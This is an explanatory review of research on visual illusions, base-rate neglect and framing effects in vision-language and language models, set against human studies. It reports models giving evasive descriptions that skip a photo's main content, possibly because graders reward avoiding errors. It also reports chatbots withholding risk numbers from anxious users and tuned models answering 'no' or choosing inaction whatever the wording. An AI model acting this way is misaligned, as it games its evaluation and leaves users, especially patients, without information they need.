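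Mao and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 on both kinds of question, with the right answer for each. On contrast illusions, the trained model gave the pixel answer to 83.9% of questions about pixels and the human answer to 79.0% of questions about human perception. A single model can therefore learn to report either the fact or the misperception on request. The earlier failure came at least partly from training that had not taught the model to distinguish the two questions.

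This also complicates the trend that Zhang and colleagues found. Mao and colleagues saw the same trend in two families of models, where larger models gave the human answer more often, even to questions about pixel values. That looks more like real susceptibility than the 2023 result did, because the question specified pixel values. But if the models hardly responded to the words "based on pixel values", the larger ones may still have been describing how the images appear.

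Some of the error seems to arise in vision itself. Mao and colleagues trained image-only networks, which could not learn about illusions from text, to pick the darker of two rectangles. After training on 6,000 drawings without illusions, the networks scored over 95% on new drawings of the same kind but did worse on illusions. Similarly, Corney and Lotto's small networks developed human-like errors about lightness without training on human judgements. A drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than an error that matches the human one, though, because a network may do badly on any picture unlike those it trained on.

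*AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) also uses images that no model could have memorized. The images show objects rendered from known materials under different lighting, which can make the same material look glossier in one image than in another. In tests published in November 2026, 420 people and 12 open models judged the images. People matched materials better than the models did, scoring 80.2% on the simplest task against 77.0% for the best model. The best models had trouble with many of the same cases as people. Lighting also changed their gloss judgments in the same pattern as people's, though changes in the scene did not affect them to the same degree.

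### Asking the newest models for the fact

The most recent results on classic illusions come from *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, October 2026), which tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Some drawings reversed the misleading elements, so that the other line or circle should look bigger, and others left those elements out. The models gave 460,800 one-word answers, with step-by-step thinking off or on.

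When asked which line is "actually" longer, or the equivalent question for other illusions, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. Haiku did so 3% of the time with thinking and 13% without. The models gave illusory answers more often when asked how the picture looks, and they still did so 71% to 89% of the time after Watanabe told them the truth and asked that question again.

Part of that figure could come from the wording. The question "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?" encourages the model to pick a line. Watanabe therefore counted how often the answers that picked a side picked the one the illusion favours. A model that always said "top" would score 50%, because reversing the drawings switches the favoured side. Sonnet with thinking scored 85%. By this measure and a similar one for yes-or-no questions, its answers followed the misleading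 elements in 16 of the 25 illusions.

Sonnet 5.5 thus distinguishes how a picture is from how it looks far better than the models that Mao and colleagues tested in 2024, though it is less clear that it does so by examining the picture. In every illusion drawing, the correct answer to the factual question was the one that textbooks give for that illusion. Watanabe included real differences of 10% only in drawings without the misleading elements, and Sonnet detected these at least 99% of the time. None of the 300 drawings combined a famous layout with a real difference, the combination that GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered wrongly. A model that could detect differences in plain drawings, but gave the textbook answer whenever it recognised an illusion, would have done just as well.

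The models showed signs of recitation on other drawings. In the Kanizsa figure, three notched discs seem to mark the corners of a triangle that isn't drawn. People stop seeing the triangle when the notches are turned outwards, but the models still reported a triangle in at least 90% of their answers. Both models gave the illusory answer for three other figures whether or not the effect was present, and Haiku did the same for a fourth. In a check before the main test, summaries of the models' thinking showed them naming the illusion and its typical answer before they replied.

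Watanabe acknowledges that the answers about appearance could likewise come from learning how people describe such figures. Reversing the misleading elements does not rule this out, because a model can have learned that the circle among the small ones looks bigger and then identify that circle. The study also had no human participants. The expected answers came from earlier research on perception, but some of the new drawings may have little or no effect on people.

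### Photographs, and descriptions that avoid the illusion

Classic drawings make up a tiny part of what people show to models. In *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) instead collected 650 unedited photographs of real scenes that mislead people at first glance. They kept a photograph only if the annotators' first impressions matched the mistake recorded for it, and wrote more than 3,000 questions about what was really there and why the photograph misled people. Without extended thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest in the July 2026 results at 61.39%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 59.22%. Extended thinking raised both scores by a few points but made some Qwen models worse at judging whether an object was present.

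One photograph shows a van with a grey convertible painted on its side. Even leading models struggled when asked whether the scene contains a real grey convertible. To answer correctly, a model must notice details that show the car is painted, and knowing a fact about a famous drawing doesn't help with that. Recall could still help with some photographs, because the researchers found them by searching the web for real-world optical illusions, and some probably appeared online next to an explanation.

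Zhao and colleagues also asked the models simply to describe each photograph, and sorted the descriptions by whether they matched the human impression or the physical scene. Depending on the model, about 30% to 60% matched neither. In some of these, the model gave both possibilities without choosing between them, but most left out the illusion and described less important parts of the picture. A description of the painted van might cover the street, the weather and nearby parked cars without mentioning the convertible.

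Such a description can be entirely true yet give the user neither the fact nor the human judgement. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training may encourage this. If the people or programs grading descriptions only look for mistakes, a description that avoids anything doubtful gets full marks. The researchers propose asking models direct questions about the main content of a picture during training, so that they are no longer rewarded for avoiding it. Tests with fixed answer options cannot detect this avoidance, because they require the model to choose an answer.

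### What a correct answer proves

Three drawings are enough to distinguish four hypothetical models that answer the question "which circle is actually bigger?" in different ways. The first compares the sizes accurately. The second can also do this, but it gives the textbook answer, that the circles are the same size, whenever it recognises the Ebbinghaus layout. The third gives the answer most people would give by eye, and the fourth always says "the same size".

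| How the model answers | Equal circles, with surroundings | Circle among the small ones really bigger | One circle really bigger, no surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the sizes | Right | Right | Right |
| Recalls the textbook fact | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Judges as people do by eye | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Always says "the same size" | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

The classic drawing, in the first column, catches only the model that judges by eye. A model that passes may have compared the circles, recalled a fact about them or not used the image at all. The fake illusion, in the next column, misses the model that judges by eye, because a model that is fooled by the real illusion gets the fake one right. Actual models don't fit any row of the table exactly. GPT-4o came closest to the model that recalls, but it also missed many real differences when there was nothing to recognise.

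A model that recalls a fact about a famous picture is not measuring it, because the answer stays the same when the sizes change. Nor is it seeing the picture as people do. People misjudge the classic Ebbinghaus drawing by eye but judge the fake one correctly, while a model that relies on recall gets the fake wrong. A model can also be wrong about how an image looks, as when it reports a triangle in the outward-facing Kanizsa figure, where none is drawn and people see none.

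Such errors may be harder to cope with than ordinary human ones. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist quoted by Scientific American, argues that it could help if self-driving cars made the same visual mistakes as people, because other people and existing safety systems could anticipate them. He worries more about "weird errors" that nobody has prepared for. A model makes this kind of error when it calls two plainly different circles equal because they resemble an illusion. Suppose a technician photographs two drilled holes of visibly different sizes, one ringed by small bolts and the other by large ones, and asks whether they match. A model could mistake the photo for the Ebbinghaus illusion and wrongly answer that they do.

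## Base-rate neglect and probability questions

When someone without symptoms tests positive for a rare disease, the chance that they have it is often only a few percent. Healthy people so outnumber sick ones that even a low false-positive rate produces more false positives than true ones. Yet most people assume the person very probably has the disease.

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard Medical School a question of this kind about a disease with a prevalence (base rate) of 1 in 1,000. The test for the disease had a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that 5% of people without the disease test positive. The doctors and students had to say how likely a person who tests positive is to have the disease, knowing nothing about the person's symptoms.

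The right answer is about 2%, and 11 of the 60 gave it. The most common answer was 95%, which 27 gave. Valetopoulou, Williams and Marcus (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence improve medicine's uncomfortable relationship with Maths?*, compare these figures with two later repeats. In the 2014 repeat, 14 of 61 people were right and 27 said 95%. In the paper's own survey of 60 doctors and final-year students at a British hospital, 10 were right and 34 said 95%.

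### Working out the 2%

Bayes' rule gives the chance of disease after a positive result. The vertical bar means "given":

P(disease | positive) = P(disease) × P(positive | disease) ÷ P(positive)

Positive results come from two groups, so P(positive) is the sum of the sick people who test positive and the healthy people who do. If the test never misses a case, the calculation is

(0.001 × 1) ÷ (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) = 0.001 ÷ 0.05095 ≈ 0.0196

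or just under 2%. Counting people gives the same result. Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 of the other 999 test positive by mistake. So about 1 in 51 of those who test positive has the disease.

The 1978 question did not mention missed cases, but this hardly affects the answer. If the test caught only 80% of cases, the answer would fall from 2.0% to 1.6%.

The people who said 95% probably subtracted the false positive rate from 100%. That gives the chance that a healthy person tests negative. The chance that someone with a positive result is ill is a different quantity, because it also depends on how common the disease is.

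The rule is also easy to use with odds. Before the test, the odds of disease are 1 to 999. A positive result is 20 times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one (100% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds by 20, giving 20 to 999, or about 1 to 50. The test is informative, but the chance of disease was very low to begin with. If 1 in 10 of the people tested had the disease, a positive result would mean a 69% chance of disease.

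### The dispute over whether people are making a mistake

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge probability by resemblance, as they had in the study of engineers and lawyers. A positive result is typical of a sick person, so people think the patient is probably sick and ignore how rare the disease is. In 1972 Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people weighing evidence are "not Bayesian at all". Ward Edwards had earlier found that people revise their beliefs too little, but roughly in proportion to what Bayes' rule requires.

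Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that the experiments had given people information in a form that the mind handles badly. A pocket calculator built for ordinary digits would fail on binary numbers, but that wouldn't show that it can't multiply. They proposed using natural frequencies, which are counts that a person could collect by keeping track of cases. In one of their problems, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cases and has a false positive rate of 9.6%. In natural frequencies, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer and 8 of those 10 test positive, as do 95 of the 990 without cancer. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or 7.8%.

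The counts make the arithmetic easier because they already include the base rate. Anyone who knows that 8 women with cancer and 95 women without it tested positive can get the right answer without remembering that cancer affects 1% of women.

Sixty students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule, solved 15 problems in different formats. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage counted an answer as Bayesian only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. This was true of 16% of answers when the problems used percentages and 46% when they used natural frequencies. Shorter versions, which gave fewer numbers to combine, raised these figures to 28% and 50%.

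The most common faulty method among students in the study was to multiply the base rate by the detection rate and stop there, which gives 0.8% for the cancer problem. This is not base-rate neglect, because it uses the base rate, but it ignores the false alarms and gives an answer that is too low.

Frequencies have also helped doctors, but by very different amounts. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, 48 experienced physicians estimated the chance of colon cancer after a positive screening test. Answers from the 24 given probabilities ranged from 1% to 99%. Of the 24 given natural frequencies, 16 reached the correct answer of about 5%. In a survey of 681 clinicians, *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers only from 9% to 21%. Another paper has a similarly low figure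 in its title, *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*.

Part of the benefit may come from clearer wording. Johnson and Tubau's *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (2015) quotes a frequency version of the 1978 question that 72% of participants solved. But this version also specified that the test catches every case and that a lottery had chosen the people to be tested. Johnson and Tubau add that counts help mainly when they show which group is part of which, and are otherwise not much better than percentages.

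Another objection is that few real patients are random draws from the population. Doctors usually order a test because they already suspect a disease, and the base rate among the people they suspect of having it is higher than 1 in 1,000. Koehler makes a broader version of this argument in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (1996). Koehler reads the research as showing that people nearly always give base rates some weight, and give them more when the rates are reliable. Real base rates are often ambiguous or unstable, so a researcher who applies Bayes' rule mechanically may count a sensible answer as an error.

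A commentary published with it, *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), distinguishes being allowed to treat a base rate as the probability for a particular case from being required to. A patient belongs to many groups, such as people of the same age, smokers and people with a cough, and a disease may have a different rate in each. Another commentary, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), accepts much of Koehler's critique but defends Bayes' rule as a useful standard.

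The objection can justify an answer well above 2%, but it is a poor defence of 95%. That answer would be right only if about 49% of the people tested had the disease, and nothing in the question suggests this. Readers were also told to assume no knowledge of symptoms. The doctors who said 95% were therefore almost certainly wrong about the problem they were given, even if their instincts are more accurate for patients they have examined.

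Kahneman and Tversky's account gives a model reason to calculate the answer instead of copying what people find plausible, especially since labellers may share the doctors' intuition and prefer the wrong reply. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's results affect how the model should present the number, which stays at 2%. Koehler's objection affects the number itself, so the model should state which group it has assumed the patient belongs to. It should ask why the patient was tested when the reason is unclear and would change the answer a lot.

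### Language models on set problems

Early language models made some of the same mistakes as people. Binz and Schulz found in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-3 answered the Linda problem incorrectly (cited in Jhang, 2026, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*). The problem describes Linda as a philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

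The conjunction fallacy is an error about probability, but avoiding it doesn't require a base rate. It is easy to confuse with base-rate neglect. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) uses the Linda problem to test for "base rate neglect", but a model could pass that test and still ignore how rare a disease is.

In 2023, Valetopoulou and colleagues gave the 1978 problem to ChatGPT-3.5, which worked through it step by step and got the right answer. Unfamiliar problems are a better test, though, because this one had been in print for 45 years and a model could have learned the solution along with the question, as models had with the Ebbinghaus drawing.

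Araya (2025), in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases*, adapted a probability question from a children's colouring book. A girl hides a card in one of three books. The card is next to the cat 90% of the time. The cat says the card isn't next to it, but the cat lies 20% of the time when the card is there and 10% of the time when it isn't. Out of 100 cases, the card is next to the cat in 90, and the cat denies it in 18 of these. In the other 10 cases, the cat truthfully denies it 9 times. So when the cat says the card isn't there, it is there 18 times out of 27.

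In February 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini got this wrong, reasoning that the cat was unlikely to be lying and so neglecting the base rate much as people do. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 reached the right conclusion once, by faulty reasoning, and the wrong one on a second run. DeepSeek R1 applied Bayes' rule correctly after a long deliberation. None of the three used natural frequencies until Araya told them to, and even then they often returned to percentages. One or two runs per model are enough to show that such errors were possible, but too few to estimate how common they were.

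Newer models have almost no trouble when a problem sets out the numbers clearly. In late 2026, Jhang tested six configurations of five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on newly written scenarios with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. With odds on a logarithmic scale, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

log odds after the test = log odds before the test + log of the test's strength

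On this scale, the slope of a model's answers against the base rate is 1 if the model uses base rates fully and 0 if it ignores them. The slopes were close to 1 and the errors were small, so the problems were too easy to reveal any remaining neglect.

Small models had much more trouble using the same information when it came in a story. In a pilot with four prose problems, GPT-4o mini missed the right probability by an average of 10.9 percentage points and Qwen3-8B by 29.9. Qwen3-8B had done well on the clearly laid-out problems, so it could do the arithmetic but apparently had trouble finding the right numbers in the prose. Asking GPT-4o mini to work explicitly from the base rate to the final probability reduced its error to 6.4 points. The pilot was tiny and did not include the newest models, which may well handle prose better.

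### Using base rates without being told to

A patient who asks for advice rarely supplies the prevalence, the detection rate and the false positive rate, so the model has to identify them as relevant and estimate them. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with 553 clinicians on four short patient cases and an abstract problem whose answer is 2%. GPT-4 answered each case 100 times. The table gives the median estimates of the chance of disease after a positive test.

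| Case | Reference range | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract problem | 2% | 2% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |
| Pneumonia | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |

GPT-4 solved the abstract problem perfectly, but in three of the four patient cases it was about as wrong as the clinicians or worse. In the heart case, its base rate was right: it put the chance of disease before the test at 3%, and the reference range was 1–4%. But it raised that estimate to 69% after the positive result. For that to be correct, the result would have to multiply the odds of disease by about 70, while the reference figures imply a factor of 2 or 3. GPT-4 may have greatly overestimated the test's accuracy, or it may have given the typical answer for a patient with a positive heart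 test without calculating.

In the urine case, the error came earlier. The description presented the patient as having an infection, but the patient had harmless bacteria in the urine. Some clinicians noticed this, but GPT-4 followed the label and put the initial chance of infection at 26%, when the reference was at most 1%. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these figures don't show how current models would do. The contrast between the abstract problem and the cases still shows why a high score on textbook problems is weak evidence about the quality of a model's advice.

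Doctors still have this difficulty. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found that many surgeons neglected base rates to varying degrees in their answers. In one example, a patient has a 5% chance of a broken wrist bone before a scan, and a positive scan raises it to only about 15%.

Ordinary users do little to prompt a model for base rates. In *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to use ChatGPT, Gemini or Le Chat to learn about breast or prostate cancer screening. The typical question was seven words long. Without help, people got answers that earned about 17% of the available points on one standard for health information and 13% on another. Besides base rates, these standards reward things such as balanced coverage of benefits and harms, and details about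 a particular test, which many participants hadn't asked about. Short questions were only part of the problem, because even the answers ChatGPT and Gemini gave to the researchers' detailed prompts earned less than half of the points.

Models can also avoid giving a number. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked four chatbots what words such as "rare" and "common" meant for a medical risk. ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 93.5% of its answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 30.9%. All four gave numbers less often when the question sounded anxious, so a worried patient was less likely to get a figure that could be reassuring.

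Using a base rate can also be socially awkward. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They revealed that one of the two had performed surgery and asked for the chance that this person was the doctor. The models' answers were close to what Bayes' rule required, given their own estimates of the other probabilities. Yet the models condemned a hypothetical person who reasoned the same way, and did so more strongly than human participants did.

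The surgery question was a weak test of base-rate use because the models nearly always estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery. On that assumption, the surgeon must be the doctor, whatever share of doctors are men. The condemnation is more relevant to advice, because a model that treats an accurate use of group statistics as a moral failing may leave out a base rate that the person asking needs.

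### Two replies to a worried patient

Suppose a patient tells an AI that a routine screening test has come back positive, and the figures are those of the 1978 problem. The AI could reply, "The test is right 95% of the time, so you almost certainly have the disease." Most of the doctors who got the problem wrong shared this intuition, and the patient would probably find the reply convincing. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites research in which half of the AIDS counsellors studied also told low-risk clients that a positive test meant certain infection. With the figures Gigerenzer and Hoffrage use for one group of people tested for HIV, the chance of infection after a positive test is about 9%.

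The other reply uses natural frequencies: "You probably don't have the disease, but you need a follow-up test. Of every 1,000 people who have this screening test, about 51 test positive. Only one of them has the disease, so your chance is about 2%. Did you have the test because of symptoms? If so, your chance could be much higher."

This reply is true and explains why the result is less alarming than it seems. The patient can picture the 51 people and see that most are healthy, without knowing Bayes' rule or taking the 2% on trust. A bare "2%" after a positive result from a test with a 5% error rate looks like a mistake, and the patient might reject it or suspect the model of offering false comfort.

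The reply also avoids a philosophical dispute about whether a single case can have a probability. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer criticizes researchers for ignoring the distinction between single-case probabilities and relative frequencies. On some theories, probability applies only to groups, so it makes no sense to ask for the chance that one particular patient is ill. But "1 in about 51 people who test positive" describes a group, so both sides can accept it.

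Replacing the number with a word would be worse. European labelling guidance for drug side effects uses "common" for any risk from 1% to 10%, including a 2% risk. Jackson and colleagues report that people on average take "common" to mean about 59%. The chatbots' interpretations averaged 36%, closer to the popular meaning than to the official one.

Only 21% of the surveyed clinicians got the right answer with natural frequencies, but this may not count against the second reply, because they had to work out the answer themselves. The patient only has to follow a finished answer, which should be easier, though these experiments did not test that.

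The British survey comes closer to the patient's situation, because participants saw ChatGPT's correct solution after giving their own answer. Thirty-six of the 60 changed their answer, and 30 of those 36 were then right. Even if everyone who was right at the start stayed right, at least 20 of the 60 were still wrong after seeing the correct solution. Valetopoulou and colleagues point out that the people who changed their answer may have trusted ChatGPT without understanding the calculation.

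The frequency reply could also reassure the patient too much. A 2% chance is 20 times the chance before the test, which is why the reply recommends a follow-up. A second positive on the same test would raise the chance to about 29% if the second result were independent of the first.

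## Framing effects, where no wording is neutral

In the screening example, one of every 51 people who test positive has the disease and the other 50 don't. Each fact implies the other, but a patient told only that one in 51 has the disease may worry more than a patient told only that 50 in 51 don't have it. A model that has calculated the right probability still has to choose between true descriptions of it.

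The disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper shows how much the choice of wording can matter. Students chose between a programme that was certain to save 200 of 600 people and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all of them and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 students who read this version, 72% chose the sure programme. Another 155 students read about the same outcomes described as deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the sure programme, and only 22% of them chose it.

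Each programme saves 200 people on average, so arithmetic doesn't favour either. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life gained or lost adds less than the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the felt size of an outcome is the square root of the number of people involved:

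lives saved: √200 = 14.1 for the sure programme, √600 × 1/3 = 8.2 for the gamble

deaths: √400 = 20.0 for the sure programme, √600 × 2/3 = 16.3 for the gamble

People choose the sure programme when they count lives saved, because they want that number to be higher, but they gamble when they count deaths, because they want that number to be lower.

### Survival and mortality after lung cancer treatment

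Wording has a similar effect on medical choices. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, give the wording: of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Of 100 people who have radiation therapy, all live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five.

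When the outcomes were described in terms of survival, 18% of respondents preferred radiation, compared with 44% when the same outcomes were described in terms of deaths. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%. The framing affected experienced physicians as much as patients.

*Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) offers a simpler explanation. For 100 surgery patients, the mortality version lists 10 deaths during treatment, 32 by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of five years. Each figure includes the ones before it, but a reader may take them as separate groups and add them up to 108 deaths among 100 patients. Some participants in the paper's first experiment complained about this. The survival version is harder to misread, because the 68 people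 alive after one year are obviously among the 90 who survived surgery.

They tested the idea by rewriting the mortality version to say that 10 people die during treatment, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five. With the original wording, 64.4% of students chose surgery in the survival version and 22.2% in the mortality version. With the new wording, the figures were 73.3% and 71.1%, so the framing effect nearly disappeared. In another experiment, 51.8% of those who saw the original mortality figures said the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% of those who saw separate figures for each period.

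The misreading probably doesn't explain all of the 1982 result. Macchi and Zulato found a gap of 61 percentage points when they repeated the original experiment, compared with 26 in the figures from 1986, so their Italian participants may have misread the numbers more often. But the finding changes what a model should do in this case, because someone who thinks that surgery kills more people than it does is mistaken about a fact, and clearer numbers can correct that.

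### What no ruler can settle

Vision corrects automatically for many changes of viewpoint. The 1986 paper gives the example of a white circle, which still looks white and circular at a sharp angle in dim light. But people don't automatically convert "400 people will die" into "200 people will live" before they choose. When the eye fails, we can use a ruler, but in the disease problem everyone already agrees on the outcomes, so there is nothing left to measure.

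Some framing problems do have a right answer. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. Most chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The options they turned down give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whatever happens. Only 3% chose that pair. When another 86 people saw the combined outcomes of each pair, all chose the better one.

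Once a person understands both descriptions of the disease problem, there is no error left to correct of the kind found in a wrong sum. A model can nevertheless correct the person's choice between gambles as confidently as it would correct their arithmetic.

### Whether a preference lies behind the frames

Economists have tried to infer people's preferences from choices that depend on the frame. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) count one option as better for a person only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, however they are described. They also let an analyst discard choices that rest on a demonstrable misunderstanding, which could include those of people who counted 108 deaths. But if someone understands the disease problem fully and still switches programmes when the wording changes, the method doesn't rank the two programmes. That result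 is defensible, but it doesn't help a model that must recommend one of them.

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, get further by looking at people whose choices don't depend on the frame. They assume that such people reveal their true preferences, and that a frame never pushes anyone away from the option it favours. Each student in the disease experiment saw only one version, but these assumptions make it possible to estimate how many would have switched. The 22% who chose the sure programme even when the description mentioned deaths would have chosen it in either version. The 28% who gambled even when the description mentioned lives saved would always have gambled. So

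share whose choice doesn't depend on the frame = 22% + 28% = 50%

share of those who prefer the sure programme = 22 ÷ 50 = 44%

The other half would have switched with the wording, so their choices don't show which programme they prefer. Depending on what they want, between 22% and 72% of all the students prefer the sure programme. The same calculation is more informative for lung cancer, where 18% would choose radiation in either version and 56% would choose surgery. A majority therefore prefers surgery, whatever the remaining 26% want.

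An analyst could narrow the range for the disease problem by assuming that people who switch have the same preferences as people who don't. That may be false, since people with firm views on gambling with lives are probably less likely to switch. Goldin and Reck discuss ways to adjust for such differences, but every adjustment requires assuming that the switchers have an underlying preference. Methods for training models on biased choices need similar assumptions.

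In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that economists who try to remove bias from choices wrongly assume that each person has an inner rational agent, with stable preferences that psychology distorts. Someone in a cafeteria may want cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. This person has made no error of reasoning, so better reasoning would not necessarily lead them to choose the same food both times.

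This argument is convincing for the disease problem but much less so for the two gambles or the cancer figures. Everyone who saw the gambles' totals agreed, and clearer numbers nearly removed the effect for the cancer figures. In those cases the researchers identified the mistake by pointing to a fact or a better option, without assuming an inner agent. The argument also doesn't make every wording acceptable. If a person's preference forms only when they hear the options, whoever words the options has more influence over the choice.

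*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* raises a similar doubt about AI. Anyone correcting a cognitive bias in a model has to decide what should replace it, and the paper suggests deciding whether to keep a bias by how well it performs in the world. That test would work for the gambles, because one pair pays more, but it wouldn't settle the disease problem, where the two programmes save the same number of people on average and differ only in risk.

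In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) question whether people who respond to a frame are being irrational, since a speaker's choice of description can carry information. In experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, people were more likely to call a glass half empty if it had started full, and listeners who heard "half empty" inferred that it had. Similarly, a doctor who mentions that 90 of 100 patients survive surgery may be hinting that the surgery is worth having, and a patient can be sensible to take the hint.

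The account fits a conversation with a doctor better than a questionnaire, where nobody is offering advice, although participants may still infer some. It also raises a problem for AI, because a patient can't tell why a model chose "90 survive". If the phrase is merely common in the model's training text, a patient who takes it as a recommendation is mistaken. But the model may have chosen it because it favours surgery, and then it is giving advice without saying so. A model that has a view should therefore state it openly.

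### Models that answer "no" either way

Models' own answers also change with the wording. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people on realistic dilemmas. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Two preregistered studies followed, with 474 and 491 people, and the last used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit.

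One of the two biases the researchers found was omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, which people also have but less strongly than the models. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people faced with a choice about helping others took the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also took it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required only leaving things as they were.

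The other was a bias towards the word "no". Suppose a user on an important call has a roommate with a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also "no" when asked whether to stay on the call. The user would get opposite advice depending on how they asked. On the Reddit dilemmas, rewording a question in this way shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points. 404 Media reports shifts of 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

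People hardly have this bias, so it is not a copy of a human misperception. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that researchers looked for its source in three versions of Llama 3.1. The version Meta had tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The pretrained version did not, nor did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. This evidence comes from only one family of models, and it contrasts with *Planted in Pretraining*, which traced 32 cognitive biases mainly to pretraining. But chatbot training could plausibly add an inconsistency without anyone noticing, since a labeller who sees only one version of a question can't tell that the opposite version would get the same "no".

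In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested omission bias on a larger set of 218 dilemmas. In one, a friend can put a badly injured deer out of its misery. In the first version, the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. Answering "no" to both means doing nothing each time, which leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it be euthanized in the second. The eight models answered "no" to both versions in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas, and in each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model did so less often. Asking models to consider moral principles before answering also reduced this pattern, though some then leaned towards intervening in both versions.

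Those rates probably overstate how often models give inconsistent advice, because the researchers kept only dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed. On all 657 valid dilemmas, the average rate was about 17%, compared with 30% on the selected ones. The test also can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", because inaction always meant answering "no". And the two versions describe slightly different situations, whereas the two descriptions in the disease problem describe the same one. Someone might reasonably think the decision is the friend's, and so neither order the killing nor prevent it.

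Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several of these influences in ten recent models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. The study varied whether the question asked if the model approved or opposed a course of action, and whether "yes" or "no" came first in the list of answers. The effect of swapping "approve" for "oppose" then splits into two parts:

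gap with "yes" printed first = effect of the word + effect of its position

With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed a course of action 91 percentage points less often when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". The word itself accounted for 70 of those points and its position for the other 21. The position effect reverses when "no" comes first, so the gap would then have been about 49 points. Huang notes that this estimate rests on fewer usable answers than planned. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers.

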